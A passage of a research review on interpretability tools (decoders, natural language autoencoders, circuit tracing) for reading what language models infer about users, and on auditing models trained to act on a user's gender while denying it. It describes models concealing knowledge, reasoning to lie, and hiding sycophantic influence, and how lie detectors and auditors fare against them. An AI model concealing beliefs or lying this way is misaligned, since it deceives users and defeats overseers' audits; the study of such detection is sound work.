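A decoder's answer comes with no explanation. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, also from Transluce, inserted a step between the activations and the decoder that people can inspect. An encoder compares the activations at each token with a list of 32,768 directions, which it learns in training and which the researchers call concepts. It keeps the 16 that score highest and sets the rest to zero:

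*h*′ = *E* · TopK(*W h* + *b*).

Here *W* holds the concept directions, *b* adjusts each concept's score, and *E* turns the remaining scores back into a list of numbers that the decoder takes as input. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

Training has two stages. In the first, which needs no labelled examples, Llama-3.1-8B processes passages of web text, and the encoder and decoder learn together to predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the previous 16. In the second, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about users from SynthSys, with gender and age held out.

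After training on 36 million tokens of web text, the new decoder was about as accurate on gender and age as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. Sixteen concepts per token are therefore enough to represent these attributes, at least for users whose system prompts reveal them. The encoder and decoder had to be trained together, because accuracy was poor when Huang and colleagues substituted concepts learned separately by a standard method.

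An automated system wrote a description of each concept from the passages that activated it most strongly. In one example, the system prompt identifies the user as a woman and the user asks about brain fog. The relevant concepts include one that responds to words such as "her", "girl" and "she". In another, the system prompt mentions "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the relevant concepts are described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the conversation. The concepts probably respond to something broader about men than these two names.

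Vague descriptions are a problem too. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time. As supporting evidence, Huang and colleagues found that in 48 of 50 cases, a highly active concept had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in all kinds of text. Measuring how often it is active on harmless requests would show whether it is related to refusing. The intermediate concepts give an auditor something to check, which a LatentQA decoder does not, but vague descriptions make that check less reliable.

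### Whether a decoder reads or guesses

A decoder is a language model that knows a lot about people, so it might recover the word "kimchi" from the activations and infer on its own that the user is Korean. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection more generally in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first released in September 2025. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. A decoder that only recovers the input, or answers from its own knowledge, provides no privileged information.

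Their first experiment used six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of decoders, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly on average, the same as the model scored when given only the text and the question, without activations. For Ministral, another small model, the text alone gave a higher score than the decoder (68% against 61%). Good scores on these questions therefore can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the input text.

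Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a decoder to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15 and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method got 82% of the currencies right, while the LatentQA decoder reading the same layer got 78%. For athletes' sports, the figures were 76% and 83%.

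Li and colleagues ran the experiment with the clearest implications for user models. They trained a subject model on biographies of invented people, which gave each person's country, favourite food, favourite sport and so on. The decoder had not been told any of these facts. In one version, people's attributes matched what their names suggested. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives accuracy on country of origin.

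| Biographies | LatentQA decoder | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when a stereotype would have given the right answer. On the shuffled version, its answers across attributes matched the original, stereotypical biographies better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. If a decoder did this when asked what a subject model had inferred about a user, it would report its own stereotype as the subject model's guess.

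The decoder may have failed, however, because the subject model's activations barely contained the facts. In an extended version of the made-up biographies, a linear probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time for new people, with at most ten possible answers per question. Even then, the decoder's errors would be a problem, because it gave plausible details that it had not read from the activations. A false detail that a readout presents as if it came from the activations is called a confabulation.

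Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the decoder, but not the subject model, on the made-up biographies. A decoder that reported only information from the subject model would have scored zero, but this one's answers matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time. Some of those matches must have been lucky guesses, given how few options there were. *Activation Oracles*, a later paper, partly addresses this problem, finding that decoders with more varied training can recover facts that were fine-tuned into a model and do not appear in the input.

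### The Transluce results under this objection

The objection is weaker for SynthSys, because the decoder receives activations only from the user's message, and the words of a question about calories don't reveal how often the user exercises. But the activations for "calories" may contain traces of the system prompt that the decoder could recover. In SelfDescribe, the cue is in the message itself, so recovering the word "kimchi" would be enough for the decoder to answer.

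The objection still stands on PRISM, where the decoder agrees with the subject model's revealed belief more often (73%) than with the truth (61%). The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, so if it recovered the gist of a conversation and guessed the user's gender afresh, it would tend to make the same mistakes. We would therefore expect this result whether the decoder read the subject model's belief from its activations or made its own guess.

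Asking the subject model directly is close to Li and colleagues' text-only test, because the model receives both the conversation and the question. When given a list of options, the 8B model often did as well as the decoder. The decoder did better on gender, but this may be because the model tended to avoid the question. Training a decoder on hundreds of thousands of answers about users would remove that tendency whether or not the activations helped. The forum post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a similar effect on topics that Chinese models censor. A related decoder revealed more of the censored information when it received no activations.

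A fairer comparison would train another copy of Llama on the same questions and answers as the decoder, but give it the text of the conversation instead of the activations. If this model matched the revealed belief on PRISM as often as the decoder did, the activations would add nothing to what an outsider could guess from the transcript. Li and colleagues trained such a model for their factual questions, but Choi and colleagues' comparisons do not include one.

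The edits are stronger evidence that the decoders use the model's activations. The decoder detected when the "France" neurons changed the model's behaviour even though the text stayed the same, and steering through the all-layer decoder changed what the model wrote about the user. A decoder that relied only on the original words could not have produced either result. These results justify some confidence that Choi and colleagues' decoders can detect a strong, artificial change in the user model. It is less certain that they can detect the much fainter guesses that form in an ordinary conversation, for which the best evidence is 73% agreement on one attribute in one 8B model.

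The training data is another reason for caution about ordinary conversations. SynthSys reveals attributes through system prompts, often by stating them directly, and Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated attributes did poorly on natural conversations. Decoders may transfer better, but the study did not test any because each model and dataset would have required training a new one.

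Zhao and colleagues propose using one model to reconstruct the text from the activations, without seeing any question, and a different model to answer from the reconstruction alone. Their system scored 0.608 on the same tests where the LatentQA decoder scored 0.475, and on clinical summaries it invented patients' names far less often than decoders trained on questions. The reconstructions were often repetitive, but a person can read them and see where an answer came from.

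This only partly solves the problem of detecting silent inferences. The reconstruction might contain "Eiffel Tower" and "exchange rate", and the model that answers the questions would then have to infer that the user is French. Its answer would not show whether the model being studied had made the same inference.

Asking a decoder about the user can also produce an answer when the subject model has made no guess. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the LatentQA decoder answered every question, although its average score was below one half. If asked for the user's religion, such a decoder will probably name one, even when the subject model was only converting a currency.

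## Descriptions of activations made without a question

A decoder answers only the questions an auditor asks, and the auditor may not know which ones to ask. Choi and colleagues trained their decoders on 80 user attributes, but a model may infer something about a user that nobody has thought to list.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they developed at Anthropic and used to audit Claude models before release. An NLA takes a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about what the activation appears to contain. It isn't given a question, so if it mentions the user's nationality, the idea can't have come from the wording of a question.

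### From numbers to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In an NLA the code is ordinary text. Two models do the work, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of one token of a fixed prompt, which asks for a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description *z* and tries to produce the original numbers. Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

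*L* = E ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²,

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns more reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. Nobody has to know what any activation means, whereas Choi and colleagues needed examples with known answers.

The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. During the main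 training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style. In early experiments without a warm start, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. With the warm start, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

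FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The remaining 20% to 40% of the variance is missing from the descriptions. A faint guess about the user could easily be in that part, because the verbalizer loses little reward by leaving it out. A description that doesn't mention the user's gender is therefore weak evidence that the model has not inferred it.

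Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in cases where they could predict what an activation should contain. They report that the descriptions reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, when a reader could infer them from the context. Scores on their five tests rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

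The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore don't show whether Claude inferred the trait or the verbalizer worked it out from traces of the wording, as a decoder might work out "Korean" from "kimchi". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer is less able to do this because it receives only one activation, not the whole conversation. But they call this speculation, and a single activation can carry a good deal of the preceding text.

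### The user who seemed to be Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered entirely English prompts in another language. In the main example, a person in distress writes in English and mentions vodka, and the model replies in Russian. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations refer to Russian even at tokens before "vodka". The model processes text from left to right, so the mention of vodka cannot explain those earlier references.

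The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This result doesn't depend on the NLA, and it confirms that the model did not need the word "vodka" to answer in Russian.

Next they examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, with a different language in each. They searched the descriptions for the names of languages. The language the model would switch to appeared persistently, well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that named foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern. However, the model switched in all five conversations, so these examples can't be used to tell how often the descriptions name a foreign language when the model then answers in English.

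Because the references to Russian came so early and on so little evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data. They thought somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the original language in an English prompt and to answer in that language. The researchers later found training data that fit this description.

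The discovery explains the behaviour well but doesn't show what the model had inferred. According to the descriptions, the model inferred that the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. But in the faulty data, the original language of the prompt was always the language of the response. The model could have learned "this person is Russian" or merely "the reply to this text will be in Russian", and a search for the word "Russian" would count both. A test could distinguish the two by asking for something in English that depends on nationality, such as where the user should renew a driving licence.

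Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to a decoder that would have led them to the same observation. This seems a little overstated, since a reply in Russian would make most people wonder what the model thought the user's language was. They argue more convincingly that a decoder asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can give a plausible yes without reading the activation, while the verbalizer gets no such hint.

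### How much of a description is true

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. The text the model was reading says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reports a clause about someone's real full name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

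Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this kind of confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about a text's theme were the most reliable. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* (2026), a forum post, reports that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. The false claims are usually related to the text. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a real Joseon dynasty chronicle that the passage did not mention.

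Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred from token to token were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims.

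By these standards, the references to Russian are relatively trustworthy, because they concern a theme and persist over many tokens. However, the descriptions at neighbouring tokens are not independent. The activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may repeat a mistake.

NLAs for smaller models do worse. Lek and colleagues tested the four that Anthropic released for models with public weights. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text, and the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did worst. The descriptions still contain information about the text. A second model that read only the description could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

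These percentages are hard to interpret for silent inferences, because Lek and colleagues' judge marks a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. If the model wrongly concluded from a few turns of phrase that an English speaker was Russian, and the NLA correctly reported that conclusion, the judge would count the report as a confabulation. The percentages measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the user wrote, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often it is wrong about what the model inferred.

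More training doesn't make the claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, the share of correct claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training.

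In a more worrying experiment from the same post, Claude wrote false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 with an ordinary warm start, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong. This may be because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of the summary about that word reached 0.67. If the last word accounts for most of the score, the verbalizer's score improves little when it describes the user accurately.

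Training removes some kinds of error. In another experiment, Claude worked a love of ancient Carthage into all its summaries. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, fewer than 1% of the descriptions mentioned the city, probably because the words took up space without helping the reconstruction. An NLA is therefore unlikely to keep naming Russian merely because its first examples taught it to. A false claim can survive, however, if its wording happens to help the reconstructor.

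Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the reward. For activations scaled to length 1, as in these NLAs, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve after reading a description *z* is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖,

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of the activations that the description could stand for. A description that rules out half the possibilities without changing their average earns nothing extra. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. On three models this kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards descriptions for predicting the activation, so it can reward a useful falsehood too.

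### Looking for Colombia in Qwen

In *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Potes Velasco and colleagues used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to ask whether a single cue leads the model to represent a user as Colombian, a question that resembles the Russian case. They wrote 15 short scenarios, each in Spanish and English, for 30 prompts in total. Five scenarios mentioned Colombia or something unmistakably Colombian, five contained one subtle cue, such as the name of Bogotá's transport system, TransMilenio, and five contained no national cue.

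The researchers divided each prompt into four equal parts and had the NLA describe the activation at the last token of each part. Claude Sonnet then coded the 120 descriptions for mentions of nationality, social class and stereotypes, and had to quote the words that justified each positive code. The coding failed for one description. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned a nationality.

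| Cue and what counts | First quarter | Second | Third | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cue, any nationality | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtle cue, any nationality | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| No cue, any nationality | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Subtle cue, Colombia only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| No cue, Colombia only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a subtle cue, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a nationality steadily more often as the prompt went on. At the end of the prompt, they did so significantly more often than with no cue (p = 0.023). But the NLA often named the wrong country, such as Spain, Turkey or Canada, and this result includes those mentions.

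Potes Velasco and colleagues treat mentions of Colombia as the proper test of their hypothesis, but the evidence on that measure is much weaker. The subtle cues produced four mentions in 39 descriptions. The same statistical test applied to Colombia alone is not close to significant (p ≈ 0.47 for both the third quarter and the end of the prompt). Even the p-value of 0.023 is not corrected for the four comparisons made, or for each scenario appearing twice, once in each language. The researchers present the study as a pilot, and it is best read as a demonstration of the method. Four mentions are too few to support their conclusion that Qwen "comes to represent Colombian identity" from one cue.

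This NLA's errors make it hard to use on short messages. In the second quarter of the prompts with explicit cues, every description was about something unrelated, such as Google's marketing or a Tesla conference. The description for an English prompt about a Colombian health insurer mentioned the American companies Blue Cross and Aetna. Another description mentioned Barcelona, although the prompt was only a question in Spanish about when the last metro runs at weekends. Qwen may represent people who write in Spanish as being in Spain, or the verbalizer may have added a familiar city.

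Even the correct answers don't necessarily show that Qwen inferred the user's nationality. One description identified TransMilenio as a Colombian transport system, but that is a fact about TransMilenio, which a tourist planning a trip could also mention. To show such an inference, the researchers would need descriptions that attribute Colombian nationality to the user, or an answer from Qwen that presupposes it. They read the activations only while Qwen processed the prompts.

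### Picking out an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers of technology Šekrst and Geld argue that better data would not remove the underlying difficulty. They distinguish a description that identifies an activation from one that explains what the activation does. Their example is a description with two clauses: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score.

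Reconstruction therefore tests whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation, and a description can pass while being wrong about the activation's role. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out without establishing what he did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly conjectures that the training rewards a description for distinguishing its activation from others, not for being true.

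Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which could suggest that the reconstruction score measures truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that the deleted claims were all about the text, and so were identifying claims. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model is thinking. False claims close to the subject also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, as one would expect if the score measured closeness and not truth.

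In the Russian case, the word "Russian" may well identify the activation. The claim that the model believes it is talking to a Russian is an explanation, and the reconstruction score gives it no support beyond the support it gives the word alone. The champagne test and the training data do support it. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other methods in this way to support their case studies, but are more critical of Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The announcement does also warn that the explanations can be wrong, and that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the conversation.

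They propose three conditions for treating a description as evidence. The first, independence, requires researchers to test a sample of the explanations by intervening on the model and checking whether it behaves as predicted. The second, reference, requires reporting the identifying and explanatory parts separately, so that readers can see which the score supports. The third, stakes, requires stronger checks where a mistake would be serious. It also requires publishing the error rate for claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

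An NLA makes one such intervention easy. Someone can edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme that Claude was about to complete. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description made the model end its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. An auditor could likewise change "Russian" to "Korean" and see which language the model replies in. Šekrst and Geld accept this as a test but warn that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to an instruction in the prompt. A reply in Korean would show that the activation affects the choice of language, but not that it represents a belief about the user.

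Their most serious complaint is that auditors lack independent checks where they most need them, for example when a model may have a hidden goal. Guesses about users are easier to check. A researcher can ask the model for a biography of the user, or for advice that depends on nationality, and compare the answer with the NLA's description. Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Potes Velasco and colleagues report such a comparison for their nationality examples. It would be a better test than another count of mentions.

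### Tracing a stated guess back to neurons

Another approach starts with what the model writes about the user and works backwards. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contribute to a particular output. These neurons and the connections between them are called a circuit. Most of the paper is about grammar, arithmetic and geography, but one case study is about user models.

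Tracing needs an output to start from, so Arora and colleagues had the model write out its guess. In one example, the user writes about lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The researchers write the start of the model's answer, up to "gender =", and the model continues with "Male". Choi and colleagues used the same kind of request to measure revealed beliefs.

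They then score every neuron for its contribution to that word. If *v* is a neuron's activation and *m* is the total score that the network gives to its most likely next tokens, the contribution is

*v* · ∂*m*/∂*v*,

the neuron's activation multiplied by the effect of a small change in it. A neuron gets a high score if it is strongly active and the output is sensitive to it. To make the calculation reliable, the researchers replace the network's non-linear steps with linear approximations that match it on the input in question.

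A neuron may contribute to every answer, whatever the user's gender, so in a second step Arora and colleagues look for neurons that distinguish between users. They use the AUC, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for their probes, but apply it to each neuron's contributions, comparing male examples, for instance, with all the others. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the neuron consistently contributes less for that group.

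One neuron in layer 24 of 32 had an AUC of 1.00 for male users. It supplied about 5.2% of the output score on the male examples and 1.0% on the others. The best neuron for female users reached 0.90, and three for non-binary users reached 0.999 or higher. Several of these neurons have automatically written labels related to gender markers, pronouns or gender identity.

These neurons may have more to do with writing the word "Male" than with guessing that the user is a man. In the paper's geography example, the circuit for "Austin" includes late neurons that promote that word, as well as neurons that represent Texas. A gender neuron in layer 24 could be either type. Steering the gender neurons might have helped show which type they are, but the case study does not report doing this. Choi and colleagues' experiment with nationality neurons shows that neurons of this kind can change what the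 model writes about a user, but they had selected those neurons for their effect on the output.

Arora and colleagues call their dataset "relatively contrived" and draw one general conclusion from it, that the model's inferences about the user are difficult to read because they are not stored at a fixed token position. This is a problem for any method that has to choose which tokens to read. Chen and colleagues' control probes read the end of the user's message, and Potes Velasco and colleagues read four tokens per prompt. If the model forms its guess at "heavy weights" and retrieves it only when it reaches "gender =", a reading taken elsewhere may miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same difficulty in a safety test. They found no sign in the NLA's output of Claude's suspicion that it was being tested, even at tokens next to the words in which Claude expressed it.

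Running an NLA on every token would avoid having to choose which ones to read, but the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Circuit tracing finds the relevant positions itself by following contributions back from the output to where they began. It needs an output that depends on the model's guess, so the researchers in this case study made the model write down the user's gender.

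## Models trained to use a fact about the user while denying it

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary chatbot has guessed about its user, so it is hard to tell whether a readout of the guess is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to make an assumption they have chosen. For example, they train it to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then give an auditor a way to question or inspect the model, and count how often the auditor identifies the gender they chose.

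This design also prevents the wording of the questions from revealing which gender the model assumes. The researchers train one copy of the model to assume the user is a woman and another to assume the user is a man, then ask both the same questions. A classifier that saw only the questions would be right half the time, so the wording floor is exactly 50%.

### Training a model to keep the secret

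Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an instruction hidden in code, and one acts on the user's gender. For the gender models, they started with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with public weights. They trained each one on 500 first-person questions with answers suited to one gender. For example, the training answer to a question about daily iron needs is 18 mg for the female version and 8 mg for the male version.

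Another 150 examples taught the models to decline when users asked for their own gender. The models then often confused the user's gender with their own, so the researchers added 75 examples in which the model, asked for its gender, replies that it has none. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, because training on a narrow topic can shift a model's activations on every topic and make a secret unrealistically easy to read. This happened with the secret-word models in an earlier draft of the study.

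To check that the models had learned the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues gave them 400 two-option questions, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The trained models scored far above the original Gemma, and about as well as Gemma did when the prompt stated the gender. But some of these questions closely resemble the training examples, and one is again about iron intake.

The researchers asked the models for the user's gender in 100 ways, such as "Settle a bet for me, am I a man or a woman?", and collected ten replies to each. The auditor, a smaller model called Gemma 3 4B, was told that the hidden fact was the user's gender and had to answer "male" or "female". When given only the question and the reply, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the replies revealed nothing that it could use.

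### What helped the auditor

Cywiński and colleagues then gave the auditor extra evidence from one method at a time. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of a turn and the model continues it. The auditor can begin the model's reply ("The gender I've concluded for you is:") or the user's next message ("For your information, I am:"). The second version relies on the idea that the model learned secrecy as a rule for the assistant, which may not apply when it is predicting the user's words.

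Other methods read the activations. The logit lens, which Chen and colleagues also used, shows the words that a middle layer favours. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, each with a label based on the text that activates it. Cywiński and colleagues read the activations at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's message, and ranked each feature *f* by

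score(*f*) = *ā*(*f*) · log(1 / *d*(*f*)),

where *ā*(*f*) is the feature's average strength at those words and *d*(*f*) is how often it is active in text generally. The second factor lowers the rank of features that are active almost everywhere. The auditor took the labels of the top 200 features, discarded those unrelated to gender, and guessed from the rest.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correct when the user asks about gender | Correct on ordinary questions |
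|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50% | 52% |
| Prefilled user message | 98% | not tested |
| Prefilled reply | 95% | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature labels | 87% | 85% |
| Logit lens | 66% | 68% |
| Sparse autoencoder, words closest to each feature | 61% | 58% |
| More random sampling of replies | 60% | not tested |
| Words closest to the activation itself | 58% | 56% |
| Replies after adding noise to activations | 57% | not tested |
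| Prompt full of examples of broken secrets | 56% | not tested |

Prefilling needs no access to activations, and it did best for all three kinds of secret. On the coded instructions, its two versions scored 96 and 97 out of 100 for similarity to the true instruction, compared with 52 for the best method that read activations. However, even the best method found the secret word only 7% of the time.

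When the researchers applied the activation methods to the original Gemma, none helped the auditor with gender, so the methods were clearly picking up something that training had added. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that these methods lag behind prefilling because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. That explanation fits the secret-word models, but not the gender models, whose activations were about as informative on direct questions as on ordinary ones. The user's assumed gender could be read from the activations at "I" and "my" even in a question about posture at a desk.

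The words that the logit lens produces can be readable but still ambiguous. For the male model and the posture question, the 200 highest-ranked words included "masculinity", "Steve" and "Mike", but also "Women". The researchers think that the model represents the two genders in closely related ways. They also conclude that word lists helped the auditor more than feature labels did across their tests. For gender, however, feature labels did better, by more than 20 percentage points on direct questions.

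Prefilling was also very sensitive to phrasing. Before the main test, the researchers tried ten ways of starting the reply. The best got the gender right 88% of the time, while "My analysis shows your gender is" was right 45% of the time, slightly below chance. The researchers could choose the best phrase because they knew the answer. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model might get conflicting results from the ten phrases and would have no way to check which were right, but could reasonably start with a phrase that had worked on a model with a known secret.

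### Decoders and a simple direction

*Activation Oracles* tested a LatentQA-style decoder on the same gender models. Its training set of about a million examples included Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of predicting nearby words. The decoder was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, never on those of a secret-keeping model. In the test, it read a gender model's activations on questions such as "What gender do you have on file for me?" and had to name the gender being referred to. It was right 97% of the time, and 99.5% when it read only the last ten tokens.

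This is a good reply to the objection that decoders merely recover the input text, since both models were given the same text. It is weaker evidence that decoders can find whatever a model has inferred, because the decoder had been trained on this attribute, with 48,000 examples about the gender of people in texts. Performance also depended on choices that an auditor could not check without already knowing the answer. With Pan and colleagues' data alone, the best learning rate gave 91% and the next best gave 65%.

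The same kind of decoder did badly on a more natural form of hidden influence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released decoders for Qwen3 on reasoning in which a model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The decoders could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning the user had not swayed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data only modestly reduces such decoders' invented and vague answers.

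A much cheaper method works about as well on the implanted gender. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave a language model tools for handling activations and a searchable store of 26 million of them, each with its surrounding text. For gender, this agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute. Subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other gives a direction *d*. The agent's answer depends on whether

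*d* · (*h*_trained − *h*_original)

is positive or negative, where the two activations come from the secret-keeping model and the original Gemma at the user's "I" and "my".

This method was right 94% of the time, averaged over direct and ordinary questions, compared with 91% for the activation oracle and 72% for a sparse autoencoder. It is essentially a linear probe, and 25 pairs of sentences were enough to build it. The agent writes those sentences itself, so the store of activations in the paper's title seems to contribute nothing.

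The averages hide that the oracle did better when the user asked about gender, while the agent did better on ordinary questions, which are closer to silent inference because the user has not raised the subject. The sparse autoencoder got 58% on direct questions, compared with 87% for Cywiński and colleagues' version on the same two models. Balasubramanian and Feizi gave their guesser 20 labels instead of 200 and read a different layer, so either change could explain the gap. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the step that keeps only gender-related labels. The method therefore works for an auditor who already suspects gender, but it would probably have failed for one looking for anything unusual.

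### Whether the model believes what it hides

A model that gives iron advice for women and declines to discuss gender may hold no belief about its user. It could have learned two separate habits, answering first-person questions as if a woman had asked them and refusing questions about gender. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises this objection to most secret-keeping models. A denial counts as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, and the paper reports little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of models that other researchers had trained.

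The gender models were tested on tasks unlike the training questions. One task asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner", in which the verb takes a masculine or feminine ending depending on the speaker's gender. Similar endings in Portuguese first led Viégas and Wattenberg to the idea of a user model. Cooney and colleagues built new versions of the gender models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and these carried the assumed gender over to such tasks much better than Cywiński and colleagues' models did.

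The new versions write out their reasoning before they reply. When a user asks whether the model thinks they are male or female, the female version reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this, and then denies it. This reasoning is stronger evidence of a belief than an answer about iron, and anyone who can see it doesn't need a readout.

Cooney and colleagues used these models, along with others that hide different behaviour, to test lie detectors. Three of the detectors used activations or the probabilities of the model's words. Their typical balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 models that had learned to lie in training. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

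These low scores are compatible with the 97% for activation oracles because the tasks differ. The oracle chose between two genders for a model known to be hiding the user's gender, while a lie detector has to detect whether a model is hiding anything. An auditor of a commercial chatbot has to determine this first, and the available detectors are poor at it.

Models sometimes fail to report a guess about the user even though they weren't trained to hide it. One experimenter found that Llama-3.2-3B answers "child" for users of almost any age. To ask less directly, the experimenter assigned each of four age groups a random six-character code and told the model to include the code for the group it thought the user belonged to. Accuracy was low, and again highest for children. As with the stated guesses, steering the model towards the correct group made the codes more accurate, and steering it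 away made them less accurate.

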